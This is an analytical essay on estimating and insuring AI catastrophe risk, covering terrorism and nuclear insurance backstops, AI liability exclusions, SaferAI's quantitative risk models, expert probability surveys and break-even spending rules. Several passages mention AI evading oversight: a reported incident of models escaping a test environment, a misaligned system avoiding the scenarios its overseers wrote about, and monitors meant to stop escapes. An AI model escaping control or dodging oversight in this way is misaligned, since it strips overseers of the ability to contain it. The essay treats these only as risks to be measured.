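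This is only one success, and cases where insurers priced a new technology badly may get less attention. An estimate accurate only to an order of magnitude also couldn't distinguish 0.4% from 0.6%. But it would be good enough for many rankings, because a funder may often be choosing between risks whose expected losses differ by a factor of fifty.

Lloyd's runs a separate test of whether syndicates would have enough cash after a disaster. Syndicates must assume a 1-in-200-year American windstorm or, where it fits their business better, their own most severe liquidity event. They must also assume their investments lose value at the same time and some reinsurers pay late. A syndicate that mainly insures against cyberattacks can therefore test itself against a suitable disaster without estimating how often one would happen.

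### Exclusions and state backing

After September 11, insurers and reinsurers began excluding terrorism from commercial policies. An exclusion leaves the harm unchanged and makes the customer bear it. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their contracts and loans, and Trout and colleagues describe grounded flights and halted construction projects.

In 2002 Congress set up a federal backstop for terrorism losses. Insurers must offer terrorism cover in certain commercial policies, but customers may decline it. The government pays only if the industry's losses from certified attacks reach $200 million in a year. Each insurer then pays losses up to 20% of its premiums from the previous year, plus a fifth of anything above that. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would pay the first $200 million and $100 million of the remaining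 $500 million, and the government would pay the other $400 million. The program covers at most $100 billion of losses a year, and the government later recovers some of its payments.

Congress could write these rules without estimating the chance of an attack, but insurers still had to set a price. The U.S. Treasury estimates that insurers earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, excluding captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves. Before adjusting for inflation, that is roughly enough to cover one more attack on the scale of September 11. The program expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it.

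The United States divides nuclear accident losses into three layers. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Because every operator would help pay for a large accident at any plant, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. Trout and colleagues note that the scheme has earned the government a modest profit. But no American accident has been large enough to reach the government's layer, so the profit is weak evidence of what a very bad accident would cost taxpayers.

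Cyber insurance has no backstop of its own. Insurers commonly exclude losses from war, attacks by states and failures of critical infrastructure. The terrorism program can cover a cyberattack only if the Treasury certifies that people carried it out to coerce the public or influence the government. A faulty software update that stopped thousands of businesses would not qualify. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, therefore wants a separate federal program for cyber reinsurance (FDD, 2026). The terrorism program would not cover an accidental failure of an AI model either, and it probably would not cover harm from a model that had escaped its developer's control.

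### The insurance market for AI

Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in *silent coverage*, which is coverage under older policies that never mention AI. Insurers have often neither priced nor measured this exposure.

Many insurers are now removing AI coverage from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. The standard definition of generative AI covers any system that learns from data and can create content. It treats a chatbot that drafts a letter the same as an agent that moves money, although the agent can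 do far more damage.

A few specialists sell dedicated AI cover, either as an add-on to an existing policy or on its own. It may pay for losses from false answers, leaked data or copyright claims, with limits of up to $50 million. Insurers control the risk of one failure causing many claims at once by keeping limits low and by excluding large outages and other failures at the underlying model's supplier. A business insured against its own chatbot's mistakes may therefore have no cover if the model it shares with thousands of other chatbots fails.

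Even that exclusion is hard to apply, because without detailed logs an insurer often can't tell whether an agent's expensive mistake came from the underlying model or from the way the customer set up the agent.

*AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report from CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models, sorts possible AI losses into six "event families". They include faulty output, attacks on the system, physical damage and the failure of a supplier that many companies depend on. An insurer can check which of its policies might pay for each family. This is a sensible way to find silent coverage, but an event set would also need an estimated rate and loss for each event.

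AI may also make ordinary cyber insurance harder to sell. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion article, argues that insurers depend on the delay between when a danger appears and when it causes losses, which gives customers time to protect themselves and insurers time to set a price. If AI systems find and exploit flaws faster than companies can repair them, many customers could suffer losses at once. The article predicts that insurers will respond by raising prices, adding exclusions, or no longer covering some cyber risks.

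### Pricing AI without a claims history

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed plan so far for a larger AI insurance market. Its contributors come from insurers, AI developers, universities and research groups. Trout and two others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains one of the AI safety standards the report compares. The company would therefore benefit if insurers asked customers for certification.

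The plan replaces missing claims data with tests of the customer's AI system. In simplified form, the price is:

premium = average loss × chance of a loss per use × amount of use × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose an AI customer-service agent handles a million conversations a year. Tests suggest that one in 50,000 will lead to a claim, and similar mistakes by human staff cost $10,000 each. The expected annual loss is 20 claims × $10,000 = $200,000. If profit is 20% of the premium, the premium before adjustments is $250,000. The insurer can repeat the tests whenever the system changes, whereas a table of past claims would soon be out of date.

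One of the adjustments is for failures that hit many customers at once, and tests of a single customer's system do little to help set it. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that this is the most uncertain part of the price. If one underwriter multiplies the premium by 1.5 and another by 5, the customer pays $375,000 or $1.25 million, and there is no record of large shared failures to show which multiplier is more accurate.

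The same report compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. The incident index combines sources such as public databases, companies' safety disclosures and lawsuits, while the usage index draws on message counts, business spending and the amount of text that models process. From 2023 to 2025, incidents each year grew by about 100% and use by about 350%. Over the two years, incidents therefore rose about fourfold (2²) and use about twentyfold (4.5²), so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

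Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. The indexes also combine so many different things that it is unclear what their ratio measures. The result held up in their sensitivity tests, but those tests can't correct for a bias that affects most of the sources. The report notes elsewhere that agents often fail without anyone noticing and that many lawsuits end in private settlements. If the index had captured half of all incidents in 2023 and only a tenth in 2025, that would explain the entire fall. A change that large seems unlikely when press interest in AI was growing, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall. Measured use can also rise without more opportunities for harm, for example when a model writes more text to complete the same task.

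The ratio also leaves out the size of the losses. If incidents per use fell to a fifth but the average incident became five times as costly, the expected loss per use would stay the same. The report cites signs that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. These selected examples can't establish a trend in the average, but an insurer should not lower its estimate of the largest losses just because minor incidents have become rarer per use.

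For AI catastrophes, Trout and colleagues suggest layered insurance like that for nuclear power. Private insurers would pay first, AI developers might then share losses through an insurer they jointly owned, and the government would cover the largest losses. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to provide almost no cover for events that cost more than $50 billion.

### Losses that insurers don't count

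An insurer's ranking of risks can differ greatly from society's even when both use the same probabilities. Suppose one insurer covers all of Risk A from the invented example at the start, but its policies would pay at most $10 billion for Risk B, the 0.5% yearly chance of a $500 billion loss:

| | Average annual loss to society | Average annual loss to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk A | $500 million | $500 million |
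| Risk B | $2.5 billion | $50 million |

The insurer loses ten times as much from A as from B, which reverses society's ranking. If B's loss tripled to $1.5 trillion, the insurer's figures would not change. Bankruptcy limits the insurer's loss further. If it has only $4 billion to pay claims, its owners lose that money and the remaining $6 billion of claims goes unpaid, so B costs the insurer an average of $20 million a year.

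Real insurance also leaves many losses uncovered. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses. Companies with cyber insurance recover only 28% of their losses in an average breach. Insurers have little reason to count diffuse harms that nobody can sue over. Insurance could not compensate for human extinction, because no insurers or claimants would remain.

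Insurers can still help to prevent large disasters, because many precautions prevent both small and large losses. A liability insurer also pays for harm to outsiders, up to the policy's limit, so it has a reason to demand safeguards that protect them. It has less reason to do so when nearly all the damage would be above the limit. If preventing Risk B cost $100 million a year, society would gain $2.4 billion a year on average, but an insurer that paid for it would lose $50 million a year.

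Governments and funders can use insurers' tools without adopting their limits. A regulator that prescribes an AI scenario should test hospitals, banks and power companies against it, as well as insurers, and should count deaths and uninsured damage in full.

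## Estimating the chance and cost of an AI catastrophe

To rank a possible catastrophe against other risks, a funder needs to estimate both its probability and the loss it would cause. If no such catastrophe has happened, an analyst can estimate the probability by listing the ways it could happen, breaking each one into steps, estimating the probability of each step, and combining those estimates. The analyst should also state how uncertain the result is. Nuclear engineers did this for reactor meltdowns in the 1970s, and several groups have recently tried it for AI.

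### The Reactor Safety Study

By 1975 none of America's large water-cooled power reactors had melted down, and they had not run long enough for the rule of three to give a useful bound. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the chance of a meltdown anyway, in its Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. An *event tree* starts with a mishap, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. A *fault tree* starts with one failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backward to the broken parts and human errors that could combine to cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the event tree's branches.

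Suppose a cooling pipe in a nuclear plant breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and two emergency pumps each fail 1% of the time. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, and a pipe break leads to a meltdown once in 10 million years. If there is also a 0.1% chance that a single fire disables both pumps, the chance of losing both rises from 0.01% to 0.11%, and these meltdowns become eleven times as frequent. A fire did disable several safety systems at once at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, after a worker's candle ignited the cables.

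The study estimated about one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the trees as a method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Nobody could be sure that the trees included every path to a meltdown, and the data on failures with shared causes were poor. The panel could not say whether the estimate was too high or too low.

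In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The accident partly vindicated the study, which had found that small leaks and operator errors mattered more than the huge pipe breaks that most worried regulators. But the study had modeled two plants of other designs, and it had mostly considered operators failing to act, rather than turning down working equipment as they did at Three Mile Island.

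If American plants had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would have given only a 2.5% chance of such an accident. At the insurers' estimate of 1 in 400, the chance would have been about 70%. One accident can't settle the true rate, but this one was almost 30 times as likely under the insurers' estimate. The study's list of weak points was evidently more reliable than its estimate of their combined probability.

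AI analysts have less to work with than nuclear engineers, who had blueprints and could test pumps and valves. AI developers train their systems on data instead of assembling them from parts with known functions, so an analyst has no comparable list of components to put in a fault tree.

### Listing what could go wrong

*Dark Speculation* sorts possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues want an organization to keep moving events out of the third group. In their proposal, one team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and what it would cost. The organization adds these figures to the estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the total, and commissions another story.

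The calculation comes from insurance, where each kind of catastrophe is modeled as arriving at random at an average yearly rate λ and causing an average loss ξ, so the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. Suppose observed kinds of event cost an average of $300 million a year, and underwriters give an imagined event a yearly rate of 0.2% and a loss of $200 billion. The imagined event adds 0.002 × $200 billion = $400 million a year, which brings the total expected loss to $700 million a year.

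An analyst who relies on history might still notice a share π of the imagined risk without any formal exercise. The estimate then falls short by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is 25%, the analyst estimates $400 million, which is $300 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues prove that this shortfall exists for any number of imagined risks. They also show that the analyst understates how widely losses could vary.

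The proof shows that the history-only estimate must be lower than a total that includes the underwriters' figures, but not that it is less accurate. The larger total is closer to the truth only if the underwriters' figures are roughly right. If the true expected loss from the imagined event is $400 million but the underwriters put it at $1.2 billion, their total is $800 million too high, while the history-only estimate is only $300 million too low. In this example, the history-only estimate is more accurate whenever the underwriters overestimate the imagined risk by more than 75%.

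Carpenter and colleagues allow for this danger, which they call hyperanxiety. They keep the two teams apart mainly to guard against it, since an underwriter who did not write the story can more easily give it a rate near zero. The separation helps only if underwriters judge these rates better than the writers do. Underwriters have priced many fires and storms, but they have never seen a claim for an AI system that escaped its developer's control.

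The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive at a steady rate and independently of one another, whereas real attacks often cluster after someone discovers a new weakness. Writers may keep producing stories that resemble earlier ones. A misaligned AI system might avoid the paths its overseers had written about, which is a reason to keep some stories secret. Some possible catastrophes will always remain unimagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that an analyst who has worked through many stories may become overconfident about those that remain.

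Stories are useful even without good probabilities if they include a point where somebody could have prevented the disaster. The paper therefore recommends that writers include such points, so that a government or developer can look for a remedy there.

In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues adapted nuclear-style risk assessment to AI, which offers a more systematic way to list hazards. Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, summarize the method. Its taxonomy's top-level categories are capabilities (what an AI system can do), domain knowledge (what it knows), affordances (what its tools and permissions allow), and impact domains (which parts of society it could affect). Assessors ask how each category could contribute to harm. They consider both competence and incompetence, since a system that manages a power grid could cause harm by pursuing a bad goal skillfully or a good one badly.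 They then trace the paths that could lead to harm, working both forward from the system and backward from the harm.

The taxonomy makes it harder to overlook a whole class of hazard just because nobody has written a dramatic story about it, but it can produce more scenarios than anyone can analyze. The two approaches would work well together, because the taxonomy would show which areas have no stories yet.

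Some catastrophes may fit neither a scenario nor a list of failures. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) rejects fault trees, event trees and step-by-step probabilities for analyzing loss of control. It instead considers methods for mapping who controls what and for identifying how small variations in ordinary work can add up to danger. For example, a company might gradually give AI agents more authority until nobody could take it back, even though an analyst would not have marked any single step as a failure.

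### SaferAI's six steps

The research group SaferAI has published the most detailed procedure for putting numbers on a scenario. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent a larger area of risk, by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage from a success.
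3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI, using past cases and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as scores on a test.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for the expected yearly damage.

The method's best feature is that it starts from a world without AI. An analyst can estimate that baseline from decades of ordinary crime records, and has to guess only what AI adds.

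In an invented example, each attempt has four stages. Without AI, the stages have success rates of 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%, which multiply to a 2% chance that the whole attempt succeeds. With AI, the rates rise to 60%, 50%, 60% and 30%, and the overall chance rises to 5.4%.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
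| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 5.4% | 2.7 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | 1.25 |
| Expected damage per year | $80 million | $608 million | 7.6 |

The expected damage rose more than sevenfold, although no stage became more than 1.5 times as likely to succeed. Testing one ability at a time could easily miss an increase like this.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the best AI of the time raised the expected damage compared with no AI. An AI system able to do every task in the two tests used would raise it substantially further. All four factors contributed to the increase, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

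Human experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine risk models. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide 50 best guesses, with a range and reasons for each, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other risk models, SaferAI had a language model answer as five different experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. On the scenario estimated both ways, the language model predicted less total risk than the specialists did, and with more confidence. The gap was wider for more capable AI, the case where a regulator would most want to know the risk.

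The seven-out-of-nine result therefore comes mostly from a language model's estimates about language models. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and present them so that critics can identify which estimate they dispute. The calculations also use late 2025 as the baseline for "current" AI. The best systems at that time completed about 55% of the tasks in one test and 12.5% in the other, and AI has improved a great deal since.

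Uncertainty in the factors multiplies too. Suppose an analyst knows each of the four factors to within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 9. If the analyst has misjudged AI in general and errs in the same direction each time, the product could be wrong by a factor of 3⁴ = 81. The simulation partly allows for this by taking all the factors in each run from a single expert, so a pessimist's high estimates are multiplied together.

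Multiplying best guesses also gives a lower answer than averaging over the whole range. For a typical skewed distribution with an uncertainty factor of 9, the average is nearly twice the median. Estimating average annual loss requires the average, as it does with a logic tree.

### How multiplication can mislead

If several steps have a shared cause, multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates the chance that they all succeed. Suppose an attack has three steps, and there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is very good at this type of work. If it is, each step has an 80% chance of success. If it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step's overall chance of success is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%.

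The chance that a model completes all three steps is 0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.1³, or about 10.3%. Every step depends on the same ability, so a model that completes the first is more likely to complete the others. An analyst who treats the steps as independent gets 0.24³, or about 1.4%, which is less than a seventh of the correct figure.

SaferAI tries to avoid this error in its cyber models by asking experts for the chance that each step succeeds, given that the previous one did. In this example, a careful expert would give 24% for the first step, 57% for the second and 76% for the third, which multiply to the correct 10.3%. But people may find it hard to revise their estimates that far for a success they have only imagined. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook this dependence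 between steps.

Splitting a scenario into many steps can make its estimated probability too low. An expert who gives each of ten steps an 80% chance, just to avoid sounding too certain, ends up with about 11% for the whole chain. The estimate can also be too low if it ignores alternative routes, since a blocked attacker may find another one. If there are three independent ways past a stage, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance of getting past it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

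Vivid stories inflate the estimate. When a writer explains how each event leads to the next, each step can seem more likely than it is. Suppose a story has eight steps with a true chance of 30% each, and readers give each one 50%. They will overestimate the story's probability by a factor of (0.5 ÷ 0.3)⁸, or about 60. Two stories may also describe much the same event, and an analyst who adds their rates will count the loss twice.

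Adding detail to a story makes it less likely, even if it makes it more convincing. A blackout that criminals cause with an AI agent during a heat wave can't be more probable than a blackout from any cause. An analyst can check whether detail is distorting estimates by asking some experts for the probability of the detailed story and others for the probability of the general event. If the story gets the higher estimate, its detail has probably misled someone. But the probability of one detailed story is far too low to use for the whole class of events it illustrates, so underwriters need to know whether they are pricing one specific attack or every attack of that kind.

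### Bayesian networks and the problems they leave

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. It can represent a shared cause directly. In the three-step example, a variable for the model's general ability would have an arrow to each step. Learning that the first step has succeeded raises the probability that the model is very able from 20% to 67%, which in turn raises the estimates for the other steps.

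SaferAI already writes each scenario as a simple network of this kind. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks instead to estimate whether an AI system has crossed a level of risk at which a government or developer should act. These networks would include defenses and other conditions that affect many attacks, rather than following one attack from start to finish. Under the proposal, researchers would likely start with small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions.

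The size of a network's tables is a serious constraint. A variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, and someone has to justify each one. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poorly suited to modeling attackers and defenders who respond to each other. SaferAI's approach is easier to fill in and works well for questions such as which stage of an attack to block. A network is better for questions about thresholds and shared causes, if someone can supply the numbers.

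In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the conclusions of a workshop at which 22 experts compared the two approaches. Both approaches share several problems. Most current models treat their inputs as independent because accounting for relationships between them takes so much work. The number of pairs that might be related rises from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Models also describe a fixed attack against a fixed defense, although both change from month to month.

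Analysts also can't model every scenario, so the total for the ones they choose may be only a lower bound on the risk, assuming the estimates for those scenarios aren't too high. A lower bound can be enough to justify a precaution, but it can't show that a system is safe, since the danger may lie in a scenario that was left out, as it partly did at Three Mile Island.

The hardest problem is checking the result. Flood models can be checked against flood records, but there are no recorded AI catastrophes to compare with a predicted rate. The workshop's participants suggested testing whether small changes in the inputs alter the conclusions, and comparing parts of a model with experiments. They also favored several models with different structures over one official model. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard prevents more of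 it. As with the hurricane models that share the same storm records, such agreement is weaker evidence if the modelers consulted the same experts.

### What experts estimate

Some researchers skip the steps and ask experts for the probability of a catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts gave ratings and reasons, saw one another's anonymized answers, and could then revise their own. For 18 of 24 types of risk, they put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 10% or more if organizations and governments added no new AI safeguards. The average was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both fell to about 12%, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

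These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the definition of a catastrophe is broad. It includes more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss above $100 billion or severe damage to something intangible, such as democracy. For comparison, a repeat of Hurricane Andrew could cost insurers nearly $100 billion today. An expert who gave a high probability may have been thinking of a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody.

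The published interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows roughly how much the average estimate would change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't mean that the true chance probably lies in that range, and a bias that most AI experts share would not widen it.

If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and probably share causes. For example, the same AI-designed weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. A funder therefore can't add these 24 probabilities together or treat them as shares of a budget. Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, and they may have chosen to study those risks because they already thought them serious.

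Forecasting tournaments give far lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, which in one case required 800 million deaths. The definitions must explain part of the difference, but nobody has asked the same people both questions in a way that would show how much.

Estimates of the chance of human extinction also vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause it by 2100. The median *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the views of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 with those of people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University.

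| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, broadly defined | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting tournaments | AI catastrophe, strictly defined | 2030 | 0.01%–0.35% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
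| AI researchers in the 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Harvard audience before the event | Much the same, with slightly different wording | None | 50.5% (mean) |

The wording of a question can change the answer considerably, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Views also shift quickly. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines would match human abilities moved from 2060 to 2047.

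Experts disagree about AI's abilities as well as its dangers. In a 2025 survey that the same paper cites, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous open question in mathematics, by 2040 at about 81% or more, while another quarter put it at about 30% or less.

### The case against these probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for this risk.

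Extinction from AI has no good reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases that forecasters can use to estimate its probability. Car insurers do have one, and choosing a somewhat different group of drivers might change their estimate by only 20%. People have compared AI extinction to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

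Without an incident record, a forecaster can rely on a tested theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large such an impact would have to be. AI has no equivalent theory, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI.

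That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously. In the 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave an estimate at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th. Participants discussed their forecasts for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found ordinary speculation, not quantitative models. Averaging the estimates wouldn't help if most forecasters shared the same bias. They might, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up AI research or forecasting.

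A good track record does not show that a forecaster's estimates of rare catastrophes are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet reliably showing that the first was better, on a mixture of common and rare events, would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

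Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government needs to explain its restrictions to the people it restricts for them to be legitimate, and that a risk estimate without evidence doesn't explain them. The danger is greatest when officials multiply a doubtful 1% risk by billions of lives and conclude that almost any restriction is worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and they support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects. They want policies that would help across the whole range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

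### What a rough estimate can still do

Many decisions don't need a precise probability. If a safety program costs $100 million a year and would halve the chance of a $500 billion loss, it pays for itself on average when the yearly chance of that loss is above 0.04%. An analyst who puts the chance between 0.1% and 5% can recommend the program despite being uncertain by a factor of 50, but one whose range is 0.001% to 1% can't, and should say so. Wisakanto and colleagues accordingly place scenarios in broad bands of likelihood that span orders of magnitude.

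Analysts can also test parts of an estimate when they can't test the whole. Researchers can run trials in which some novices get an AI system's help with a task and others don't, then compare the difference in results with what the experts predicted. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage, analysts should review it if yearly figures show no effect or rise much faster than predicted.

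The point about track records is weaker for a forecaster who specializes in rare events. By the rule of three, if a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none happens, those chances were probably too high. A few hundred forecasts can show that someone greatly overestimates rare events, but an evaluator would still have to show that skill with other rare events carries over to AI.

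A funder who declines to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and spends nothing on preventing one is acting as if the chance were too small to matter. Japan's earthquake committee did much the same when it left out a five-segment rupture, which in effect gave it a rate of zero. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government can adopt precautions that are worthwhile whatever the risk. That is a good reply where such precautions exist, but it doesn't help with an expensive precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk is high. They are also confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay objects that the uncertainty applies in both directions. The criticism is fair, because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a restriction would raise it.

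Their objection still holds for the estimates they mainly had in mind, those of human extinction or of loss of control over AI far more capable than people. The later steps in these estimates have no measurements and no close precedent, and better evidence on the earlier steps can't make up for this. If an analyst knows four steps well but can place the fifth only between 0.01% and 10%, the total is uncertain by a factor of at least 1,000. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, which helps in estimating an early step. The incident gave almost no information about the chance that an escape would end in permanent loss of control.

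The objection also applies to survey averages whose authors can't show what produced them, and to any decision that depends on whether the risk is 1% or 3%. It is much weaker for AI-assisted fraud, cyberattacks and outages at a shared supplier, because analysts can start from the rate of similar events without AI, measure some of what AI adds, and compare their forecast with the next year's losses.

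An analyst who publishes a number should give the range, the scenarios it covers, and the step that contributes most of the uncertainty. A regulator can work out what to measure next from "between 0.01% and 1% a year, with most of the uncertainty coming from how long hospitals could manage without the system," but not from "about 0.3%."

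## Dividing effort between recorded and unrecorded risks

A funder with a rough range for the chance of a catastrophe still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Risks A and B, the hypothetical pair introduced at the start, show how much the answer depends on the funder's decision rule. A costs an average of $500 million a year, while B, a 0.5% yearly chance of losing $500 billion, costs an average of $2.5 billion a year.

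### The break-even cut

Suppose the funder can spend $100 million a year. If that prevents 20% of Risk A's losses, it saves $100 million a year and just pays for itself. Spent on Risk B, it saves as much if it lowers the yearly chance by only 4%, because 4% of $2.5 billion is also $100 million. The general formula is:

break-even cut = cost ÷ (yearly chance × loss)

| Yearly chance of B | Average annual loss | Cut at which $100 million pays for itself |
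|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $250 million | 40% |
| 0.5% | $2.5 billion | 4% |
| 5% | $25 billion | 0.4% |

A funder who doesn't know how likely B is can still ask whether $100 million could plausibly cut its probability by 4%, or by 40%. Tests can provide part of the answer. Suppose a quarter of B's probability comes from AI agents that escape a test environment, and a new monitor stops a fifth of the escapes that would otherwise succeed. The monitor then cuts B's probability by 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%, which is more than the 4% needed if that probability is 0.5%, but far less than the 40% needed if it is 0.05%.

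US agencies make similar calculations when they can't put a figure on a rule's benefits, for example when the rule would make a terrorist attack or financial meltdown less likely. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, argues that this *break-even analysis* works best when an agency can give at least a lower or upper bound for the benefits. Without either bound, the agency should say what information is missing and what would have to be true for the rule to be worth its cost.

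Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that agencies can set such bounds well, because they tend to leave out unlikely disasters and become more confident that there is no danger with each year that passes without an accident. Farber also warns against asking only whether the harm will probably exceed the break-even point. Suppose an analyst gives 90% weight to Risk B having a yearly chance of 0.05% and 10% weight to its having a yearly chance of 5%. A program that cuts Risk B by 4% would save $10 million a year in the first case and $1 billion in the second. The program will probably not pay for itself, but its average yearly saving of 0.9 × $10 million + 0.1 × $1 billion = $109 million exceeds its cost.

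### Benefit per dollar

Ranking by expected loss puts B first. But a budget should depend on what the next dollar achieves, and the cheapest remedies for a risk run out. These invented figures show the yearly savings from each successive $100 million:

| | First $100 million | Second $100 million | Third $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | $200 million | $120 million | $70 million |
| Risk B at 0.05% | $25 million | $9 million | $4 million |
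| Risk B at 0.5% | $250 million | $90 million | $40 million |
| Risk B at 5% | $2,500 million | $900 million | $400 million |

With $300 million to spend and a 0.5% chance of B, the funder does best to put $200 million into A, the smaller risk, and $100 million into B, which saves $570 million. All $300 million should go to A if B's chance is 0.05%, and to B if it is 5%.

This rule needs an estimate of how well each program works. For B, that estimate has to come mostly from experts, some of whom may have a conflict of interest because they want grant funding.

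Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same reasoning to human extinction. US agencies value preventing one expected death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American economic output per head. In the central case, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over about a decade, that spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of that risk, and that spending can remove at most half of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output each year on reducing the risk, even with no weight on future generations.

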